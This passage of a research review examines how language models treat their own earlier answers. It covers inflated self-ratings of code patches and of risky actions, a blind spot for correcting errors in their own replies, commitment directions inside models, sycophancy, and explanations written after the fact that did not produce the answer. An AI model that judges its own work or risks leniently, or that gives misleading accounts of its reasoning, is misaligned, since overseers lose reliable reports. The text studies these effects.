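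Even if every effect comes from the context, as the first half of this objection says, that doesn't refute a psychological explanation, just as the role of neurons doesn't refute one in people. Hussain, Mata and Wulff argue more generally, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, that people who dismiss models as "just" predicting the next token need to say which capacity the models lack. But a psychological explanation still has to predict something that sensitivity to wording doesn't, and Study 2 doesn't supply such a prediction.

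In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues deny that they attributed human experience to GPT-4o and announce new data that they say "invalidate" the commentary's evidence. Data would have to show two things to settle the matter: a larger shift in ratings when the model wrote the essay than when it read the same essay by someone else, and an effect of choice that disappears when someone else wrote the essay.

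### Evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated Study 2 on a newer model. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) applied four psychological frameworks, including cognitive dissonance, to several models. It reports that the models contradicted themselves, which is different from rating a subject in line with an essay they had written about it.

*Who Flips?* provides the best evidence on authorship. Every model abandoned its answer more often when the prompt attributed the counterargument to the model itself than when the same counterargument was anonymous. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points. It was 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, but only 0.9 for Google's Gemma-4-26B and 0.5 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. There was little room for a difference in models that nearly always or almost never changed their answers. So telling a model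 that it wrote an argument can make the argument more persuasive to it, though naming any author might have had some effect.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes later work by two of the original researchers, in which GPT, Gemini and Claude paired pleasant words with their own names and unpleasant words with a competitor's. This tendency disappeared in the developer interface, where the models had no information about which model they were. It returned when the researchers added that information, and a model given a false identity favoured that identity instead. If GPT-4o does have a functional self, at least part of it may be a description in the prompt.

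The effect of the essay itself is better supported, since Cummins and colleagues found it through both the developer interface and the chat interface, and it doesn't depend on who is right about selfhood. If the owner of the bicycle-repair business has a model draft an investor pitch for the second van and then asks for its honest opinion of the van, the pitch is likely to raise that opinion, even if the owner tells the model to ignore it. A pitch the owner wrote and pasted in could do the same.

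## Rating the same work in the same conversation and in a new one

After GPT-4o wrote an essay about Putin, it rated Putin rather than the essay. People who ask a model to check its work usually want it to rate the work itself. Khullar and colleagues tested whether that rating depends on where the work appears in the conversation. They collected ratings from ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

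### The same patch in three places

The central test uses SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. A model reads a report and the relevant files, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The software's own tests show whether the patch works. Khullar and colleagues chose bugs that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common.

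The models then rated the patches' correctness out of ten. In the baseline, the user presented the patch in a new conversation and described it only as a proposed patch. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared in the model's own turn, and the user asked for a rating in the next message. In the same-turn format, the user asked for a patch and a rating together, and the model gave both in one reply.

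Self-attribution bias is the amount by which a patch's rating in either of the last two formats exceeds its baseline rating. Inflated ratings do some harm by themselves, but the main concern is whether the ratings still distinguish good patches from bad ones.

The usual measure of this is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. Writing p for the passing patch's rating and f for the failing patch's,

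AUROC = P(p > f) + ½ P(p = f)

Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

| Format | Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | User turn of a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | The model's preceding turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | The same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

Ignoring ties, the ratings ordered about 1 in 100 pairs wrongly in the baseline and 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

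The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, which brought the two groups closer together. Adding one point to every rating would not have changed the AUROC, because the patches would have stayed in the same order, and a developer could have corrected for it by requiring a higher score. The ratings of passing patches probably had less room to rise, which may explain part of the difference, but the extra leniency still went mostly to patches that a review is supposed to catch.

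Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which model these figures describe. In a figure caption, they say that GPT-5 rated its own patches, but in the text they name Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. GPT-5 is more likely, because the caption is more specific and identifies both the author of the patches and the judge. Either way, the figures come from one model, not an average over ten.

The baseline of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a judge that reads a patch without running it. Khullar and colleagues posted a summary of their work on the forum LessWrong. One reader noticed that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano in the baseline, and asked whether the ratings carried much information. The direction of the bias is better supported than its exact size, because the bias appeared in every model, though not on every task.

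The models also rated the risks of their own actions lower in the same conversation than in a new one. Occasionally, they rated an action as harmless in the same conversation but very dangerous in a new one.

### Placement and stated authorship

The obvious explanation is that a model rates work more favorably when it identifies the work as its own. If so, telling the model "you wrote this" should have much the same effect as placing the work in the model's turn.

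Khullar and colleagues checked this with patches that contained security flaws. They kept each patch in a user turn of a new conversation and changed only the stated author, which was the judge itself, another model or nobody. Each model's average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten across these labels. Ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the turn where the model had written it. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from where the work appears (implicit attribution).

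That conclusion needs some care, because a follow-up question also keeps the earlier request in the context and is worded differently from the question in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues tried several baseline wordings, including instructions to judge objectively or fairly, and found only minor changes. Another LessWrong reader asked how much of the effect came from having the work in the context twice, and how much from the process that led up to it. The experiments don't separate the two.

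The researchers had models rate their own and one another's patches, both in the baseline and with the patch planted in the judge's previous turn. Planting a patch raised its rating most when the judge had written it, and often didn't raise it at all when another model had. This is a good argument against the wording explanation, because a follow-up question that simply invited kinder ratings should have raised the ratings of every planted patch. Self-preference doesn't explain the pattern either, because judges showed little leniency towards their own patches in the baseline.

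The bias is strongest when a model rates patches it wrote itself, and tests that present another model's patches as its own can miss it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that presented them as Claude's own. If the figure caption is right, the AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.89 involve a different judge as well as a different source of patches, so the grid of models rating one another is better evidence than this comparison.

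Planted text can have the opposite effect. When the researchers planted essays about ethical dilemmas and asked models to rate how harmful the essays were, seven of the ten were harsher on average towards those presented as their own. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

On multiple-choice questions, the models rated every option, picked one and then rated them all again. Ordinary anchoring should raise the rating of any option that the experimenter presents as the choice, whereas a commitment effect should mainly raise the rating of the option the model itself picked. The models favoured the option they had picked, but this bias was weaker and less consistent than the bias on code.

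Khullar and colleagues varied how much private reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code. The bias did not change consistently with more reasoning, though it weakened in some cases. They suggest that in those cases the conversation may have become more off-policy, because they had removed the reasoning behind the work before asking for the rating.

The on-policy result makes sense only if something distinguishes a model's own text from text planted in the same place. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a possible cue. They had five open models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the others. Every model was more certain of what came next when reading its own answers. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B with the answers in other positions, and the difference was largest when the answers appeared in the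 model's turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some leading models can sometimes tell that text in their own turns isn't theirs. Neither study tested whether models rate text more generously because they recognise it as their own.

### The same error from the user and from the model

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) studied whether models correct an error without being asked to look for one, whereas a rating answers a direct question. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 is. Tsui puts the sentence "The answer is 3" either in the user's message, which the model then replies to, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues.

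Tsui then compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that the model corrects the error equally often in both versions, and a blind spot of 1 means that it corrects only the user's error. Tsui also sets the value to 0 if the model never corrects the error in either version. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the easiest questions correctly when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot on those questions was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 0.57.

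Across 14 open models that do not reason privately before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This means the models were almost two-thirds less successful with errors in their own output than with the same errors in a user's message, not that they missed 64.5% of errors.

Tsui also tried adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. The word doesn't indicate what the mistake is, but adding it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The next table shows the models' average accuracy.

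| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems, with errors added by GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 maths problems, with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models therefore had the knowledge to fix most of these errors and didn't use it.

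Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that models learn from. In five common collections of training conversations, the typical example contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the first of these two, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models already trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

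This explanation is less psychological than commitment. A model trained on few replies that contain corrections will tend to continue as if the reply so far were right, even if it has no preference for its own work.

The two versions also differ in the error's position as well as its authorship. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new turn and can respond to what the user wrote. When the error is in its own reply, the model has to correct itself partway through, even after a sentence like "The answer is 3.", where a reply would normally end. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of the text's marker and its position, and makes claims about conversational role instead of authorship. Sycophancy, at least, can't explain the gap, since accepting the user's wrong answer would make the blind spot look smaller.

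Reasoning helped in Tsui's tests but not in the code ratings, which may be because the tasks differ. Tsui's models could notice an error partway through an answer and change course, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge finished work. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and it probably produced the inflated ratings in the AUROC table.

### Why planted errors had such a large effect

The findings conflict more seriously over planted text. Tsui's 64.5% figure comes entirely from planted errors, but Khullar and colleagues found that planting text weakens or removes the bias. If both are right, a blind spot this large needs an explanation other than this bias.

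Tsui planted the errors because a model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may not know the right answer. Planting the same mistake in both places shows whether the model can correct it at all.

One possible explanation is that Tsui never asked the models to check anything, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating every time. Planted text might matter much more when a model is just continuing than when it is told to examine the text.

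Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, provide a partial test, because in every condition they told the model to look for errors. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's visible reasoning. In some conditions they repeated the claim word for word in a user message, in calculator output or in a block labelled as memory. The model succeeded only if it explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

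On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B did so in 16.7% of cases when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, 43.3% when a user message repeated it and 70.0% when the memory block repeated it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the user message raised the rate from 53.3% to 93.3%. At least one of the outside sources produced a significant improvement in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so repetition alone wasn't enough.

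Asking a model to check its work therefore doesn't remove the problem, even when the errors are planted. But each combination used only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had already failed to correct the claim when it wasn't asked to check. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, and moving the claim made no significant difference to their final answers. A student who needs only the answer might never notice the omission, but it would matter more to the owner of the bicycle-repair business, who has to know that the estimate of one employee in eight was a guess.

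Chen and colleagues also found that part of the benefit doesn't depend on authorship. Putting the claim inside a tag that named no source raised Qwen's rate from 16.7% to 40.0%, and the memory label added another 30 percentage points. A claim set apart from the surrounding text is easier to single out. A user message also sets a claim apart, so the blind spot probably includes some of this effect.

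They argue that "Wait" is incidental, because a user message without it worked about as well. This doesn't undermine Tsui's result. Tsui added the word to the model's own reply and left the error in place, so a change of speaker can't explain the improvement.

The length of the planted text may matter too. A long patch contains many more signs that another model wrote it than a short sentence like "The answer is 3.", which any model could have written. Recognizing those signs could weaken a model's bias toward planted patches but not toward short planted sentences. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have used both measures on the same text.

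A revised version of Tsui's paper adds tests on models' own errors. Tsui took mistakes in maths and factual answers from three small models and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and test. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of their own mistakes that the models knew enough to catch.

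Even that may be an overstatement, because all the original answers were wrong, so any change, even a random one, had some chance of being an improvement. In the latitude test by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed about one in eight answers when its first answer was hidden and it received no useful advice. Without a similar baseline, we can't tell from Tsui's figures how much of the improvement came from moving the error.

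The low figures also contrast with the 0.99 for ratings in a new conversation. This is surely partly because the models in Tsui's test had only seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), far fewer than the leading models. Judging that a patch will fail is also easier than producing the right answer. The 64.5% figure measures how far placement can suppress an ability that a model has. It is a poor guide to how many of its real mistakes a model would notice if someone else appeared to have made them.

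### When naming an author matters

A second apparent conflict is about whether telling a model who wrote something matters. Khullar and colleagues found that naming an author barely changed the ratings. But in the latitude test, Gemma was no longer reluctant to change the first answer when told that another model had given it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how labels affect ratings when writing style can't reveal who made the work. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7. Each selection was labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half the labels were false.

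The average rating was about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with no label, the "own" label tended to raise ratings and the other label to lower them.

The gap of about 0.4 points is 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and the half-point that Khullar and colleagues treat as negligible is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. These percentages are similar, so the null result is better understood as showing that labels matter much less than placement. Labels may also influence a choice of story ingredients, which has no right answer, more than they influence ratings of code with an identifiable flaw.

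This still doesn't explain the latitude result, where a label removed the whole effect. The two experiments used labels in opposite ways. Khullar and colleagues added "you wrote this" to text in a user turn, where it looked like something the user had supplied. Kumaran and colleagues started with an answer in the conversation that already produced a bias, and told the model that the answer came from elsewhere. Perhaps a label can cancel a bias that placement has created but can't create one by itself.

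The material also differed. A judge can inspect the code in a patch, so its author's name adds little, whereas the source of a single-letter answer is almost the only thing that could affect how much weight it deserves. Gemma's new prompt also did more than warn about the other model's accuracy. It invited Gemma to change that model's answer, whereas the original prompt had invited Gemma to change its own.

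The missing experiment is to leave a patch in the turn where the model wrote it, state that another model was the author, and ask for a rating. If the rating fell to the level it gets in a new conversation, the two findings would be consistent. If it stayed high, the latitude result would probably depend on the answer being a single letter, or on the warning about the other model's accuracy.

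## How an earlier answer acts inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can trace how an earlier answer affects its processing between reading that answer and replying. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, published in November 2026, Marcus Armstrong did this for 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, ranging from half a billion to about 72 billion parameters. Armstrong fixed a model's answer to one yes-or-no question and measured the shift in its answer to a different question about the same thing.

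### The coupling between two answers

There were six questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. Pairing the questions about each item in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. In each conversation, the user asked one question, the model's own turn read "Yes" or "No", and the user then asked the other question. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that word, a single token (the unit of text a model processes), so any difference in the second answer had to come from it.

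Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Zero means the two are equally likely, and a positive number favours yes. Writing ℓ for the log-odds of yes, the coupling between questions q₁ and q₂ is

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | "Yes" to q₁) − ℓ(q₂ | "No" to q₁)

Suppose the log-odds ℓ of answering "Yes" to the second question are +0.8 after a first "Yes" and −0.4 after a first "No". The coupling is the difference, 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts these log-odds to probabilities of 69% and 40%, so in both cases the second answer is more likely than not to match the first.

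The same coupling of 1.2 can also make almost no difference, as when log-odds of 6.2 and 5.0 give probabilities of 99.8% and 99.3%. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests, as chatbots are) gave their answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked it alone. Averaged over all pairs, changing the first answer moved the probability of yes by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

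### One direction in the residual stream

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how a "Yes" can affect an answer many words afterwards.

A direction in the residual stream is a fixed pattern of changes to its list of numbers, such as raising the first by two, lowering the second by one, and so on for thousands of entries. Researchers can measure how far the list lies along a direction as a single number, and can change that value while leaving everything else alone.

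For each question, Armstrong took the list at the answer token when the answer was "Yes" and subtracted the list when it was "No":

d(q) = h(Yes; q) − h(No; q)

The result is the question's commitment direction. It depends only on the first question and its answer, because the second question has not appeared yet.

If answering "Yes" to "Is chess a sport?" and "Yes" to "Is chess physically demanding?" change the list in much the same way, then giving the first answer might make the second more likely. Armstrong tested this by measuring the similarity of each pair of directions on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models and tended to be higher in larger ones. It fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 after controlling for how similar the questions' wording was and how similar the model's states were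 just before it answered, so the tendency of similar questions to get similar answers doesn't fully explain the correlation.

A correlation doesn't show that the model uses these directions, so Armstrong also tested the effect of removing them. For each model, Armstrong averaged the directions from all the questions into one shared direction. Then, across a band of layers, Armstrong fixed every token's position along that direction at its average in ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% and usually nearly all of it. Most of a first answer's influence therefore passes through a direction shared by answers on subjects as different as chess, tomatoes and politicians.

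Removing one direction is sometimes less effective. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a similar edit to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced how often it gave in to user pressure by only about a quarter. The difference may come partly from the experimental design, since a single word is simpler to cancel than a user's objection.

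The edit also has side effects. Its first version made one Gemma model far worse at predicting ordinary text, although leaving the first token unedited fixed most of that. Even with that change, two small Qwen3 models reversed 34% and 40% of their answers to questions asked with no earlier answer in the conversation. The shared direction evidently carries some of a model's general lean towards yes or no, as well as any commitment to an earlier answer. Armstrong advises against using the edit in practice without testing it on the task.

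### Why the same direction can push either way

*Written Once, Read Differently* reports that every model writes its first answer into the residual stream in a similar way, but the later parts that read it respond differently from model to model. In many models, a first "Yes" usually made a second "Yes" less likely.

The next table compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions. Armstrong added the same step along the shared direction each time and recorded which way the second answer moved, to find the questions where it moved in reverse.

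| Model | Version | Pairs in which a first "Yes" favoured a second "Yes" | Questions that responded in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | Later instruction-tuned release | 12% | 96% |

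Some negative coupling makes sense, since a model that has just called a tomato a fruit should be less willing to call it a vegetable. But the questions' meaning can't explain the last row, because the figure changed with the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation) while the questions stayed the same. It was 12% when the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey, and 81% when the prompt told it to answer as a helpful assistant. Armstrong compared six models under both prompts, and this was the only one in which the attention heads' effects largely reversed.

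In the base models and the smallest tuned ones, ten attention heads accounted for the whole effect, but in the two largest models they accounted for only 28% and 40%. Researchers who find the responsible heads in a small model should therefore not expect to find an equally small set in a large one.

Armstrong calls the effect "self-commitment", but the term fits only some of these results, because a model whose first "Yes" makes it more likely to answer "No" to most other questions isn't defending a position. The experiment shows that one answer affects the next by a common route, and that training and instructions help determine the direction of the effect.

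### From carry-over to defence

The experiment also has no condition in which someone else gives the first answer. Both the "Yes" and the "No" appear in the model's own turn, so the coupling could be a content effect, in which case the same direction might appear if the user had written the word. By the definition used for the other experiments, the coupling isn't yet evidence of a commitment effect.

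A model may also carry its first answer over to the second simply because it is playing the survey role well. The role is a randomly selected adult, and the first answer narrows down who that adult could be. People who say that most politicians are honest, for example, are presumably more likely to call them trustworthy.

The answers were also single words that the model had no part in choosing. An earlier answer that chess is a sport can change a model's later answer about whether chess is a game, but this is different from a failure to reconsider the earlier answer. Someone who wants a model to re-examine a business plan needs to know about the failure to reconsider.

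Tsui came closer to isolating authorship. In the blind-spot tests, Tsui took the models' internal states when the error was in their own reply and subtracted their states when it was in the user's message, which gave a "conversational-role direction". Directions calculated from different sets of problems were similar, so they don't depend much on the particular error. In Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters, shifting the internal states along this direction made the models correct more errors in their own replies. Adding the word "Wait" also increased correction, but through an almost separate mechanism, so the label showing whose turn it is can't be the only thing that limits correction. Like the blind-spot measurements, the role direction also includes the difference in position between the two turns.

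### Coherent dialogue and copying

One explanation for this is that models learn from text in which speakers mostly stand by what they have said. In an interview or a story, someone who has just said yes rarely goes on as if they had said no. A model writing the assistant's next turn would then stay consistent with its earlier answer, whether or not that answer was right. Tsui documented that corrections are scarce in ordinary training conversations, which would strengthen the habit.

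In the table above, a first "Yes" favoured a second "Yes" most often in the base models, and less often after instruction tuning in all three families. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the account, in which chatbot training teaches models to be consistent.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, provide direct evidence on this claim. They planted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" on short moral stories as the model's earlier answer, added a neutral message from the user and asked for the verdict again. They did this at 741 points in the training of 30 open models. At the end of the first stage of its training on general text, OLMo-3 7B had a 46% average chance of dropping the planted verdict, where 50% would mean that the verdict had no influence. The model therefore hardly held to its earlier answer, despite having read a vast amount of coherent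 text. This is one model at one stage, and it may have been poor at following a dialogue. In most of the 30 models, the tendency to give in to users was present before chatbot training, which then strengthened it in some and weakened it in others.

A model could also repeat itself by copying its earlier replies. Language models readily pick up patterns from a few examples in their context, and their own replies look like examples. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied models working through mazes, online shopping and other tasks with many steps. When a model wrote a new reply, each token attended strongly to the tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier replies. As the conversation grew, the model's attention to its earlier replies increased, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

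Copying would explain why a model keeps trying the same failed move, whether or not it judges the move to be good. It can't explain why a first "Yes" would lead to a second "No", or why Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer in the latitude test disappeared when the prompt attributed the same letter to another model. Wan and colleagues treat the link between attention and repetition as an association, although training that weakened the attention pattern improved their Qwen model's average scores.

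### A formal account of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, July 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the blind spot that Tsui measured. According to the theory, a model can't detect its own errors when they don't fade as it writes.

One analysis treats an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state. For each step t, a matrix Jₜ describes how the step changes a disturbance. The product of these matrices over a whole reply is F, and its spectral radius ρ(F) is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Applying F repeatedly shrinks every disturbance toward zero if ρ(F) is below 1, and makes some disturbances grow if it is above 1. For example, if F were a single number, ten applications would reduce a disturbance to 35% of its original size when F is 0.9 and increase it to 259% when F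 is 1.1.

Their central theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two conventionally tuned models, with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. They report 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%.

The proof depends on treating a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance to its internal state, but the experiments contain no such difference. Tsui planted the error whether it appeared in the user's turn or the model's, and a language model reads its own earlier words as tokens, just as it reads the user's. The theory doesn't represent the turn's marker or the error's position, so it gives no reason for the model to treat the two versions differently.

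Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of "Wait" contradicts their theorem. They argue that a word like this triggers correction if its relative effect on the model's state exceeds (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ). When ρ is 1 or more, that threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work, and they call it "vacuous" there. To reproduce Tsui's result, they set ρ to 0.95, but under their theorem there is no blind spot to remove at that value.

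Their data are also inconsistent. They give an average blind spot of 64.5% for their four text models before any treatment, which is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models, but their own figures for the four average about 36%. The reported link between ρ and the blind spot therefore deserves little weight. Tsui's simpler explanation, that reasoning models have seen far more examples of correction, also accounts for the difference between the two kinds of model.

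### When an earlier answer is evidence

It may be reasonable for a model to defer somewhat to its earlier answer. Someone who finds a note in their own handwriting that reads "Don't sign, I checked the figures" has good reason to hesitate, even if they can't remember the figures. Similarly, a model may have reasoned privately at length before advising against the second van, and on the next turn its context may contain the advice without the reasoning.

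An earlier answer is evidence if it carries information about the correct answer that the model can't get from the rest of its context or what it already knows. Suppose a model gets a two-option question right 95% of the time after long reasoning and 60% of the time when it answers immediately, and that the two kinds of error are independent. It reasoned its way to one option earlier, but its immediate answer now is the other. The chance that the earlier answer is right and the immediate one wrong is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. The earlier answer is therefore right with probability 0.38 / 0.41, or about 93%, so the model should keep it.

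If the model reasons again at the same length and still disagrees with its earlier answer, the two answers are equally reliable and the earlier one deserves no special weight. So this argument supports deferring to the earlier answer mainly when the model can't redo the reasoning.

Hidden reasoning that the model can no longer see does not justify the boost in confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found in the latitude test, because Gemma had none in that test. If Gemma gave "b" a 70% probability and then treated its own answer as a separate report of the same reliability, it would count the same evidence twice. The odds would rise from 7 to 3 to 49 to 9, or 84%.

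Double counting is harder to notice in a long conversation. The cash-flow forecast for the bicycle-repair business, the paragraph in favour of the second van and the verdict that the plan is sound may all depend on the guess that one employee in eight will use the service. If so, their agreement is not evidence that the guess is right. A model that rereads its arguments for the van should count them once, and should not treat the conclusion it drew from them as further evidence.

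If models deferred to their earlier answers for good reasons, they should defer more to answers backed by reasons. Huang and Zhang (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, using leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They inserted a verdict on a moral story as the model's own earlier answer, either alone or with a rationale the same model had written, then asked again without any objection from the user. Their baseline was how often the model would switch if it ignored the inserted verdict and answered afresh.

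When the planted verdict was one the model rarely gave, the verdict alone cut switching to 53% of the baseline, and a verdict with a rationale cut it to 37% to 40% of the baseline. For example, a model that would switch 70% of the time if it answered afresh would switch about 37% of the time after a verdict alone and 26% to 28% of the time after a verdict with a rationale. Giving more weight to a verdict with a rationale could be sensible.

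When the user disagreed, a rationale reduced the effect of the objection by only about 3 percentage points on average. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but contained no argument, had much of the same effect. The claim was false, but the models had no way to check it, and one could defend giving such a claim some trust because the thinking may have happened out of sight.

The code ratings that Khullar and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. Models' ratings distinguished working patches from failing ones less well when given in the same conversation as the patches. The models might have had good grounds for trusting their patches in private reasoning that was no longer in the context, but that extra evidence, properly used, should have made their ratings more accurate on average.

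Even reasoning that stays in the context may be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "commit" more narrowly, to mean the point within a single reply when the model's preference between two answers settles. They had a small Qwen model answer simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, in several lines ending with a verdict. At each token, they calculated the log-odds of the two possible verdicts. On average, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, including when the verdict was wrong. Some of the intervening text therefore came too late to have formed the preference, though it wasn't necessarily insincere or useless.

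Asking the model to explain itself afterwards doesn't recover the missing reasons either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game in which a user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the model later says its number was 7, that doesn't show it had chosen 7 before the question, because it produced the 7 only after reading the question. Similarly, if the owner asks why the model recommended the second van, the model may write a persuasive reason that had no part in the recommendation. The reason could still be a good one, but the owner should check it as a new argument rather than treat it as evidence that the original advice was well founded.

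## Settings in which models drop their earlier position

Some experiments designed to test whether models defend an earlier choice have found them abandoning it. One uses Staw's investment task, the original test of escalating commitment in people. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave the task to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

### A failing investment

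In the task, the model plays a finance executive who puts $10 million of research money into one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, it learns how that division has done and splits another $20 million between the two. In half of the 2,000 trials, a predecessor made the first investment instead. The table shows how much of the $20 million, on average, the model gave to the division chosen first.

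| Who made the first investment | After a bad outcome | After a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Staw's participants put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model gave such a division slightly less, and never more than $8 million of the $20 million available.

The gap of $0.53 million is under 3% of the budget, and authorship may not explain it. When the model had made the first investment, the prompt also included a warning that senior management was watching and that the executive's job depended on sound judgment. This warning, which the predecessor condition lacked, could make a model more cautious about a failing division no matter who had chosen it. The study is good evidence that o4-mini did not escalate, though it does little to show that the model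 was harsher on its own choices.

The prompts also kept Staw's dates of 1967 and 1972, so the model may have recognised a famous experiment and avoided the mistake it is known for. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It tested gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. The effect was zero in nine of 12 versions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the rest. If recognition had been suppressing the effect, moving the problem to a different domain should have brought it back.

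An older comparison points weakly the other way. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, described a past decision and evidence against it, then asked how willing the model was to change it, from 0% to 100%. The prompt attributed the decision either to the model or to someone else. Writing o for the model's willingness to change its own decision and s for its willingness to change the other person's,

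score = (s − o) / max(s, o)

GPT-4o's average score was 0.12. A model that answered 70% for its own decision and 80% for the other person's on a single test would score 0.125, so the bias was small. GPT-4o had also not made the decision itself, but was told in the prompt that it had. On average, the 20 models in the study leaned strongly towards change on two related tests, one of the preference for whatever option is already in place and one of the tendency to hold on to losing investments.

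Barkett and colleagues also made o4-mini an adviser to the vice-president responsible for the first investment. When the vice-president proposed putting more money into a division that had done badly, the model did not support this in any of 500 trials. The other results are hard to interpret because the paper's "escalation support" sometimes means agreeing with the vice-president and sometimes means staying with the original division. The model had no earlier position of its own, so this setup tests whether it endorses someone else's mistake.

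### Two agents, and a role with a stake

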